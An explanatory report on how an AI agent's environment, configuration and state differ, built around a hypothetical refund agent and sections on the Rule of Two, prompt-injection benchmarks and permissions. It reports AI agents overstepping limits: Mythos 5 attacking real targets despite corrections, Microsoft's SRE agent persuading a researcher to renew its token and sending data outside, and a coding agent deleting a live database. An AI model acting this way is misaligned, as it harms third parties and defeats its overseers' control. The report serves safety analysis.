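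A spending limit in the agent's settings is configuration, while the money left in a daily budget is part of the agent's state. But OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effects they limit, so the shop might enforce its $100 limit at the payment service instead. The limit would then also apply to clerks, and would remain if the manager uninstalled the agent. By the three tests, it would be part of the environment, even though the manager chose the same amount for the same reason.

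This draws attention to the risk that somebody in another department could raise the clerks' limit without knowing that the agent relied on it, although it looks odd at first. The manager should record the limit as a condition in the environment that the shop controls, along with who can change it.

### Facts that exist because of the agent

The removal test can give two answers, depending on when the manager removes the agent. Willison describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, but Google suspended the account because of the number of emails. Nobody would have sent those emails if the agent had never been deployed, but they would still have been in the inbox if Irarrázaval had uninstalled it on the last day.

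The later removal date gives the more useful answer. Other people wrote the messages, no setting determined their content, and the agent had to deal with them. It would be strange to exclude attackers from the environment just because the agent had attracted them. Jackson's account also supports this choice, because his facts about the environment have to hold once the machine is running. The manager should therefore ask what would remain if the agent were removed now, rather than what the world would be like if it had never existed.

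A web page can also show agents different content from what it shows people. In July 2026, according to Willison, Ayush Paul found a way to make Anthropic's Claude leak personal information through the addresses of the pages it visited. Paul's website showed its misleading text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's software. The website would exist without the agent, so its text is part of the environment. But a manager who checked the site in an ordinary browser would see a different page, so observing this part of the environment requires looking at what the agent's own tool receives.

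An approver's habits are also hard to classify. A clerk may have started clicking "approve" without reading only because the agent sends 80 requests a day. The clerk would still have the habit the day after the manager uninstalled the agent, so it counts as part of the environment, even though the agent helped to cause it.

### The refund agent's features

| Feature | Environment | Configuration | State of the agent |
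|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Past refunds; whether it can reverse one; whether it accepts the key | Which key the agent holds | Refund requests it has started but not finished |
| Customers | Who they are and what they want | List of accepted senders | Its guess about whether a customer is honest |
| Emails and web pages | The text, and who could have written it | Permission to read the inbox or browse | Text already in its context |
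| Requests | What customers ask for | Instruction to handle only refunds | The request it is working on |
| Sensitive data | Card numbers in customers' emails | Which mailboxes and records it may read | Details it has read in this session |
| Load and time | 600 messages a day in early January | The hours at which it runs | Retries under way |
| Outages | The payment service is down | How long it waits before giving up | The shop's email tool has crashed |
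| Memory | The events that its notes describe | Whether it may save notes | The notes |
| Approval | How carefully staff check | Rule that staff approve refunds over $100 | Requests awaiting approval |
| The shop's stock agent | Its notes on orders | Whether the refund agent may read them | Tasks the refund agent has passed to it |
| Spending | A limit at the payment service | The $100 limit in its settings | Money left in a daily budget |
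| Model | When the supplier will withdraw a version | The version or name the manager chose | The version now running |

Almost every feature has entries in all three columns, so a manager who assigns a whole feature, such as "data" or "approval", to one column will misclassify some facts.

The banking proposal by Hsu and colleagues mixes environment and configuration in its account of an agent's operational design domain. It separates this domain from the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The main text describes the domain by its use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. These are mostly environmental, although the cost of a failure also depends on how much money the agent may move. But the glossary adds the "tool surface", the set of tools the agent can use, which is configuration by all three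 tests. The controls include an "environment layer" of isolated test systems and network restrictions, but the bank sets these up to contain the agent, so they are closer to configuration.

### Two rules about risky combinations

Two well-known security rules list conditions that are dangerous together. Each condition depends partly on the agent's environment, though it sounds like a fact about the agent alone.

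Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's message, follow its instructions to collect private data, and send the data to the attacker. Willison calls these capabilities and advises people not to combine tools that together provide all three. *ASTELD* similarly treats the combination as a property of OpenClaw's architecture, which runs the model and its tools with no separation between them.

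But untrusted content requires somebody who might write it. An agent that read only its owner's notes would have much less exposure to attackers, even with the same architecture. The trifecta is present if there are sources $r_1$ and $r_2$ and a channel $c$ for which

$$\underbrace{\text{MayRead}(r_1) \wedge \text{Private}(r_1)}_{\text{private data}} \ \wedge\ \underbrace{\text{MayRead}(r_2) \wedge \text{Hostile}(r_2)}_{\text{untrusted content}} \ \wedge\ \underbrace{\text{MaySend}(c) \wedge \text{External}(c)}_{\text{external communication}}$$

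The manager grants the permissions, $\text{MayRead}$ and $\text{MaySend}$. The other three terms are facts about the environment: whether a source contains private data, whether an attacker could write to it, and whether a channel reaches outsiders. The two sources can be the same, as in an inbox that contains private letters and a stranger's email. A single tool can supply all three conditions. Willison's example is a tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read issues posted by anyone, read private code and publish changes.

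Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a broader version. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while adding "change state" also covers other harmful actions.

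The refund agent illustrates the difference. It reads strangers' emails and private order records, but none of its tools can send a message, so it seems to avoid the trifecta. The exception would be if a refund can carry a note that the customer will see, which the manager would have to ask the payment company about. But the agent clearly has all three of Meta's properties, because issuing a refund changes the state of the payment service. A human approves only refunds over $100, so the agent breaks the Rule of Two. An attacker might not be able to steal the order records through the agent, but could still use it to get a $100 refund without human approval.

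Meta's suggested remedies are all changes to configuration. For an assistant that handles email, the developer could have it accept messages only from trustworthy senders, remove its access to sensitive data, or let it send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each remedy also depends on the environment, because the accepted senders have to be trustworthy, the remaining data has to be harmless, and the person has to read the draft. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

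The agent's state matters too. Meta allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, it might search the web without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before opening them. Whether a switch is safe depends on what the agent has already read. Model Context Protocol suggests that a program could treat a session as "tainted" and require stricter approval once a tool has returned untrusted content. Meta's rule doesn't specify whether "change state" includes changing the agent's own memory. OpenClaw's altered memory files suggest that it should, since a stranger's text saved there could otherwise affect a later session in which the agent reads nothing untrustworthy.

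The Rule of Two sets a minimum and does not guarantee safety. Meta warns that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Willison also added a correction to *New prompt injection papers* because Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's email leads it to post something offensive on the shop's public page. The rule also does not account for amounts, so it treats a $10 refund limit the same as a $10,000 one.

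It is also a rule for the agent's owner. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that it limits what happens in the agent's own session, so it doesn't protect other parties if the owner is the attacker. The shop can apply the rule to its refund agent but not to an agent that a customer uses to write claims.

Rules like these combine facts about the agent and the world because the harm depends on both. A stranger's email can't get the agent to move money if the agent has no refund tool, and the refund tool is much less dangerous if no stranger can write to the agent. Web browsers have long had a similar rule, which Kim and colleagues describe as allowing no more than two of untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. The data comes from the world, while the other two are facts about the program.

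Each rule works as a conditional limit, like the car's lower maximum speed in the rain. If strangers can write to an agent, the manager has to restrict what it can reach or do. The shop's customers are strangers who write to the refund agent every day, and the agent needs the order records and the payment service to do its job. To comply with the Rule of Two, the manager would therefore have to put a reliable check on every refund, including those below $100.

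## What changes when only the environment or only the configuration changes?

Suppose the shop switches its refund agent to a newer model on 1 January, and its losses double over the next two weeks. The new model may be easier to fool, or the January customers may be less honest. The manager cannot tell which, because the configuration and the environment changed together. In a simulation, researchers can hold one constant. Some have kept an agent the same and changed its environment, while others have tested different agents on the same tasks.

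### Hostile text behind the same tools

One way to change an agent's environment is to alter the text it will read. This method goes back to AgentDojo, a 2024 set of tests. Researchers give the agent an ordinary task, plant an attacker's instruction somewhere the agent will look, and measure how far it carries out the task and the instruction.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, built a larger version with 87 tasks in 28 simulated services, with 512 tools in total. Tasks take about 16 steps on average. The attacker can add text to emails, documents and database records, but cannot change the user's request, the agent's instructions, the tools' code or the model. The configuration is therefore the same with and without an attack. Programs check the final state of the service to measure how much of the user's task and of the attacker's task the agent completed.

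The researchers wrapped the attacker's instruction in six different ways. These are the completion rates for two of the seven models they tested:

| Attack | GPT-4.1, user's task | GPT-4.1, attacker's task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, user's task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Basic combined | 75.9% | 1.2% | 81.9% | 3.5% |
| Important template | 74.7% | 70.6% | 80.7% | 23.1% |
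| Multi-turn | 41.3% | 58.0% | 82.7% | 24.2% |
| Decision hijacking | 52.5% | 50.1% | 80.0% | 36.3% |
| Reasoning criteria | 78.1% | 30.4% | 81.7% | 63.2% |
| Tool selection | 74.1% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 32.6% |

Both models resisted the first attack, which earlier benchmarks had also used, but not the newer ones. Two of the newer attacks badly disrupted GPT-4.1's work for its users. Gemini's work for its users was hardly affected, even when it also completed 63.2% of the attacker's task, so a shop that checked only whether customers were getting their refunds would have noticed little wrong with Gemini.

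Since only the planted text differed, the large gaps are good evidence that the text caused them. The gaps don't show how often agents come to harm in practice, because Mou and colleagues kept only services where hostile text could reach the agent during its task. A real shop, for example, might receive one such email in 10,000. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of risk in real deployments.

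They also varied the format in which tools return results. The same attacks succeeded more often when a tool returned free text than when it used a structured format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. The format is part of the interface, and the shop could change it in its own email tool without any change in who writes to the shop.

### Services that change without notice

An environment can also become harder without an attacker. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in invented jobs in fields such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the agent chooses one of four actions, ranging from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which facts about the case matter, and the agent can try out made-up cases to learn it. Partway through, the rule changes without warning, while the agent's tools stay the same. One of the facts that mattered is replaced by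 a different one, and another starts to count in the opposite direction.

On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, eight models averaged 6.2 points more when the rule never changed than when it did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing, apparently because it already coped well with the change. The weakest models gained less than a point because they had hardly learned the first rule. So when a change in the environment barely affects an agent's score, the agent may be adapting well or may have been failing all along.

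*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) changes which tools work reliably while keeping their names, descriptions and inputs the same. The agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which is reliable at a time. The reliable group changes after turn 15. After turn 40, the experiment splits each run into branches that share the same history. In one branch the reliable group stays the same, and in another it changes to a group that has never worked before.

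Ye ran this comparison 16 times with each of four models. GPT-5.5 completed its task on 98% of turns in the branch without a new change and 87% in the branch with an unfamiliar reliable group. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, completion fell from 80% to 39%. Because the branches share a history, they can be compared more cleanly than separate runs. But the tools are simulated, and real services rarely switch so neatly from working to failing.

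*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests a different kind of change by altering the tools themselves on 123 real servers. In one example, a tool's new description included an instruction to look up station codes before searching for train tickets. The agent then searched only two stations instead of each whole city, and its score dropped from perfect to 5. If another company runs the server, this is a change in the agent's environment, but the test doesn't separate the service behind the tool from the tool's interface.

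### The same games with a different harness

Changing the configuration can have an effect at least as large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *Results*, from the benchmark's organiser ARC Prize, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

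The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can keep from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The best score for GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor, was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

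Both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from the same benchmark, so the 30-point gap is due to the configuration rather than the difficulty of the games. The adapted harness introduced preserved reasoning and condensed conversations together, so we can't tell from the gap how much each contributed. Both scores measure the model together with its harness. ARC Prize now publishes both, using one harness to compare models under identical conditions and the other to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker built for it.

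*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Rerunning the same agent can also change its score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measures this variation by rerunning seven models with nothing changed, five of them in all three of the harnesses it compares. Its results suggest that gaps as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 may not be typical. On its larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses running the same model were within 5 points. Averaged over models, Claude Code and a harness called mini-SWE-agent scored within 2 points of each other.

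Some published gaps may also reflect how carefully someone connected the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A manager who spent a month setting up one harness and a day on another could draw the wrong conclusion about them. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to remember what it has learned over many moves, which probably makes the difference between those two harnesses unusually important.

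### Telling an agent that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agent had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls these conditions deliberately permissive because the aim was to find out what the model could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project while describing the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

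Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run to test whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, the harness replaces the agent's history with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits to it, then let the agent continue. The edits stated or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

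Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits, although it could use the new information. When the investigators asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect, though the agent still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

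The target was imaginary in all of these replays. A program with no internet access made up the replies to the agent's tool calls, so nobody could be harmed. The investigators varied only the statement that the target was real, so the replays were not an experiment on the environment. In the original incident, the maintainer was a real person, regardless of how the agent described them in its reasoning.

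Changing a fact about the environment has a different effect from changing what the agent is told about it. If a real person replaces a simulated one and nothing the agent observes changes, the agent has no basis for behaving differently, but its actions can now hurt somebody. If only the summary changes and the target remains simulated, the agent may behave differently, but there is still nobody to hurt. A statement can make a deployment safer only if the model acts on it, which Mythos 5 did not do.

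By the tests for sorting a deployment's features, a sentence in the instructions is configuration even if it describes the environment, and a sentence in the agent's summary is part of its state. For example, the shop's manager could write "some customers send false receipts" in the refund agent's instructions. This wouldn't reduce the number of false receipts, and the sentence would stay there even if every customer became honest. The manager would have to test whether it made the agent more careful.

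The result may be less striking outside cybersecurity. Hacking exercises often contain simulated people, so a model has some reason to suspect that a target is simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their findings extend to other kinds of work. However, Mythos 5 behaved like most of the models they tried. Six of the seven often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

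The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, which didn't attack. Changing the configuration seems to have solved the problem, but Opus 5.5's reasoning also raised the possibility that somebody was testing it more often, and the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement came from this. If most of it did, the new model might be safer only in environments that look like tests.

### Why the effects cannot simply be added

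Changing the model might therefore have one effect in a test and another in a real deployment. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. For example, with the invented figures used earlier, the refund agent's expected loss in dollars per 1,000 messages is $50pk$, where $p$ is the share of fraudulent messages and $k$ is the refund cap.

| | $50 cap | $100 cap |
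|---|---|---|
| 4% fraud | $100 | $200 |
| 8% fraud | $200 | $400 |

Starting from the top left, doubling the fraud adds $100 and doubling the cap adds $100. A manager who had measured these two effects separately might add them and expect a loss of $300 if both happened. The loss would be $400. For any two environments $e_0$ and $e_1$ and any two configurations $c_0$ and $c_1$, the interaction is

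$$I = L(e_1, c_1) - L(e_0, c_1) - L(e_1, c_0) + L(e_0, c_0)$$

where $L$ is the loss. Here, $I = 400 - 200 - 200 + 100 = 100$. If $I$ were zero, the separate effects would add up correctly.

This case is easy because the manager could multiply the effects instead of adding them, but real agents are less predictable. In Mou and colleagues' results, changing the attack from "tool selection" to "reasoning criteria" lowered the attacker's success by 45 points against GPT-4.1 but raised it by 31 points against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. Which model is safer also depends on the attack.

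Rankings can also change with the harness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's list, which seems to use each model's best setup, Fable 5.2 is slightly behind, with 97.72%. Settings within one configuration interact too. Moving GPT-6 Astra from no extra reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points on the standard harness but only 1.9 on the adapted one, where it was already close to 100%.

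How agents compare can also depend on the kind of work. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, Claude Code with Opus 5 beat OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry and materials science, by 67.6 to 61.2, but lost to it in biology, by 51.5 to 54.5. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ranked six models in each of six environments by how often they manipulated others. The rankings from different environments had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A model's rank in a negotiation test would therefore be almost useless for predicting its rank in another job.

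A sensible new instruction may help only some agents. Ye told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last worked and to switch to another group of tools after a failure. Ye's measure is roughly the chance that, if one call were picked at random after each change, all the picked calls would go to reliable tools. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo-V2.5. Some of GPT-5.5's gain probably reflects fewer wasted calls, because it was already completing most of its tasks before the instruction by calling reliable and unreliable tools together.

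### Testing environments and configurations together

To measure how configuration and environment interact, researchers need a crossed test, which tries every configuration in every environment. Wang and colleagues ran part of one. Changing the environment by keeping the hidden rule fixed raised scores by 6.2 points on average, and changing the harness to let agents keep completed cases in their context raised them by 9.4. None of the benchmark's four settings combines the two changes. Their combined effect may not be 15.6 points, since an agent with better records might cope with a changing rule anyway.

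*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits scores on medical tasks into the parts that come from the model, the harness, their interaction and chance variation between runs. The same method works for environments and configurations. If $y_{ecr}$ is the score of configuration $c$ in environment $e$ on run $r$, then

$$y_{ecr} = \mu + \alpha_e + \beta_c + \gamma_{ec} + \varepsilon_{ecr}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The terms $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_c$ are the average effects of the environment and the configuration, $\gamma_{ec}$ is their interaction, and $\varepsilon_{ecr}$ is how far a single run differs from the average for its combination. A crossed test needs more than one run of each combination to separate $\gamma_{ec}$ from $\varepsilon_{ecr}$.

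An analysis can easily leave out the interaction between model and harness by accident. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates separate effects for models and harnesses across many benchmarks, and finds that the effects of models span a range 5.2 times as wide as those of harnesses. This is useful for judging which usually matters more. But the calculation assumes that each harness helps or hinders every model equally, and *SciWorkBench* found that this was not true of the two harnesses it compared.

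Testing every combination quickly requires many runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) crosses ten models with seven harnesses on 274 tasks, which makes 19,180 runs before any repeats. If the shop's manager chose three features of the environment and three configuration settings, with two values for each, there would be $2^6 = 64$ combinations. If a serious failure happens once in 100 runs, the manager needs about 300 runs of a combination to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 19,200 runs for all 64 combinations.

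Researchers can skip some combinations and estimate their results statistically, but then they have to assume something about the interactions they did not measure. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how 12 features of the environment affect unsanctioned behaviour, across 23 language models and 11 test environments. With two values for each feature, a full grid would have 4,096 combinations for each model in each test environment.

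To keep the runs comparable, testers also have to reset the simulated payment service before each one, use the same model version throughout, and keep the tool's interface the same when they change the service behind it. An environment described as having dishonest customers has to contain them; mentioning them in the prompt isn't enough. Some combinations of environment and configuration can't produce the situation being tested. For example, an agent without access to the inbox can't encounter a hostile email, so its perfect record there is no evidence that it would resist one.

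A further problem with simulations is that an agent might notice them and behave differently than it would with a real service. In a larger set of simulated hacking exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. More repeats wouldn't help, so the researchers would need a more convincing simulation or evidence from actual use.

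If the runs are realistic enough, a configuration's acceptable results show which of the tested environments are in its domain, $D(c)$. The shop's manager could start with four combinations, running the old and new models on copies of December's and January's emails with a test version of the payment service. This would help show whether the model or the customers caused the January losses. But it would miss anything customers do in response to the agent, such as sending a better receipt after it refuses the first one.

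## Can permissions do the work of a domain?

Trying every configuration on every kind of customer takes thousands of runs, so the shop's manager might reasonably ask whether permissions offer a shortcut. They are easy to write, and software applies them the same way every time. If they were strict enough, the refund agent might never meet conditions it can't handle, and nobody would have to describe those conditions.

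People who run software agents can control much of the environment their agents reach, whereas a car manufacturer can't control the weather its cars drive in.

### Settings that choose the world

Several tools can restrict what an agent can access or do. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without touching the rest. A network allowlist lists the addresses an agent may contact and blocks all others. A scoped credential is a login key that works only for certain operations or certain data.

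Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which the user chooses the directories and network hosts the agent can reach. The sandbox needs both limits. An agent under an attacker's influence could use unrestricted network access to send out private files, or unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and then gain network access.

The case for relying on permissions is strongest when the sandbox is closed. Suppose a coding agent works on a copy of one repository with no network access. No stranger can message the agent, no outside service can fail, and the files change only when the agent changes them. Anyone who has read the settings and the copied files knows nearly everything about this agent's environment.

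The argument also works for agents that are less confined. Let $M(c)$ be the set of environments an agent could meet under configuration $c$, and let $D(c)$ again be the set of environments acceptable for that configuration. Permissions are enough if

$$M(c) \subseteq D(c)$$

The manager can achieve this in two ways. One is to shrink $M(c)$ by cutting off part of the world. For example, an agent that loses its web browser can no longer encounter a hostile web page. The other is to enlarge $D(c)$ by limiting what the agent does. The $10 refund cap did this by keeping losses tolerable even if every customer lied.

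Shrinking $M(c)$ works only if the sandbox is as closed as its settings suggest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### "The environment is the policy"

Microsoft made the case for enforcement in a 2026 account of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. The account describes four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

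- The agent's access token expired. It read the harness's source code, worked out how to request a new token, and persuaded a researcher to complete the login.
- The agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- The agent came across a password or key in a customer's repository. It repeated the secret in its report and stored it in memory, adding a reminder not to use it.
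- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe.

Microsoft concluded that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, and summed this up as "The environment is the policy".

It rebuilt the system to match. Code that the model writes now runs in its own small virtual machine, separate from the harness, so the agent can no longer read or alter the software that controls it. The network blocks all outgoing connections except approved ones. The agent could still try to send a screenshot to the text-recognition service, but the network would block the request.

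Login keys stay outside the virtual machine too. When a program inside the machine needs to log in, it receives a stand-in that is useless by itself. A proxy at the boundary exchanges the stand-in for a real key, but only once, and only for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

Microsoft's "environment" is mostly what the shop's manager would call configuration, because Microsoft sets the virtual machine, the network rules and the keys that make it up. So the slogan is good advice about where to enforce a rule, but the customer's systems still need to be described.

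The four failures support this. The new boundary works well against the first two, in which the agent obtained something or contacted somebody it shouldn't have, but does much less about the other two. The agent was supposed to read the customer's repository, and a person had left a secret in it. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model sees them.

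Microsoft describes the shutdown as "Right authority, wrong action", although the agent also took a path that the approval rules failed to intercept. For now, the agent can read freely, needs a person's approval for any change, and cannot delete anything. Microsoft wants to relax this by having a separate guard score each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Restarting a test machine that nobody needs is different from restarting a machine that a business depends on. But the target's importance and the current state of the evidence are facts about the environment, and Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

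Even a well-enforced allowlist controls only where data goes. Microsoft points out that a thief might send a stolen key to GitHub, which the agent has to reach for its work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted outgoing routes. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a harness that checks the model's proposed actions against permission rules. They acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee of safety and still needs secure tools behind it.

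Permissions control which systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. They don't specify what those systems contain, who else writes to them, or how they change.

### A geofence in the rain

For automated cars, the closest equivalent to an allowlist is a geofence, a line on a map that the car will not cross. Khastgir's taxonomy lists geofenced areas as a kind of zone, alongside school zones and regions, according to FAME's *Zones* (2024).

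Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the driverless taxi company filed in California, shows that an ODD contains more than a map. It also specifies the types of road, the speed limits, the weather and the time of day. Waymo's cars may drive without a human driver at any hour, on any type of road its taxis can use, and in all rain and fog, but not when there is widespread snow or ice on the road.

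A car can stay within a geofence almost perfectly because it can track its own position, but the geofence doesn't control the weather inside it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems, according to the US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026).

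As a temporary fix, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This made part of the geofence depend on the weather. Such a limit protects the car only if Waymo knows in time that a flood is likely.

The refund agent's allowlist is like the original geofence. It can restrict the agent to contacting the shop's payment service, but it can't prevent an outage there or stop customers from lying.

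### Rules that software can check

Permissions can be more sophisticated than a list of addresses. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examines "symbolic guardrails", fixed rules that ordinary code applies without relying on a model's judgment. For example, code can check that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

The researchers took the written policies for three simulated agents and asked which requirements such rules could enforce. They also ran each agent with and without the guardrails. These are the results with GPT-5:

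| Agent | Requirements that fixed rules could enforce | Tasks in which the agent broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline support | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Altogether, fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing two fields or asking the user to confirm. With guardrails, the agents could not break the rules the guardrails covered. They also completed at least as many tasks, possibly because an error message gave them a chance to try something else, though the difference for the airline is small enough to be chance. Without guardrails, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated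 users tried to make it do so.

The other 26% were requirements about tone, not inventing information, following steps in a set order, and matters that call for common sense. Engineers can sometimes replace one of these with a cruder rule. Under the airline's policy, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably recognise an explicit request. It could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but then a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get nothing.

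This is good evidence that a company should enforce most of its written rules in code, but weaker evidence about domains. Before counting, the researchers set aside sentences that only gave information, such as one stating that a user's profile contains an email address. Those sentences are the closest the policies come to Jackson's facts about the environment. The 74% is therefore a share of the rules for agents' behaviour, and it doesn't measure how much of an agent's domain could be enforced in code. The three policies may also be unusual. A language model generated the medical one because the original benchmark had no policy.

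Some guardrails check the environment before allowing an action. An airline's code can block the cancellation of a flight that has already departed, because the database records the departure. The shop could likewise block each refund until the courier has scanned the returned parcel. But the code would check only the scan, not the parcel's contents, so a dishonest customer could still get a refund by posting an empty box.

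### A deletion that took nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The firm's founder, Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. Railway didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

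The newest backup Crane could then find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, according to its employee Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

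The token gave the agent a permission its task did not require, and, separately, the agent seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Abdelwahab also thinks agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production, the live system.

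Either fault could have occurred without the other. If the token had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the request, even though the agent was still wrong about the volume. If the agent had known that the volume held live data, the token would still have allowed the deletion, but the agent would have had no reason to think the deletion harmless. The shutdown at Microsoft was closer to a false belief alone, since the agent's job included shutting down machines and it misjudged whether this one was safe to shut down.

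The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but this did not prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that such rules are only advisory.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but conceded that Railway's setup process hadn't made the choice obvious. A staging-only token might not have helped if it also covered a volume that the live system used. A manager would need to know how staging and the live system shared storage before relying on such a token.

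Railway's main repair changed the agent's environment. Deletions through its API had taken effect immediately, while deletions through its website were delayed by 48 hours. Railway now applies the delay to both. The token's permissions and the agent's beliefs are unchanged, so an agent could still make the same mistake with the same token, but its owner would have two days to undo it.

### Noticing that the world has changed

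Software can block a forbidden action at once because the request contains most of what it needs to decide. If the refund agent asks to pay $150 without approval, the harness compares the amount with the approval limit and refuses before any money moves. A change in the environment may come with no request, so somebody has to choose what to measure, decide how much change matters, and respond before it does damage.

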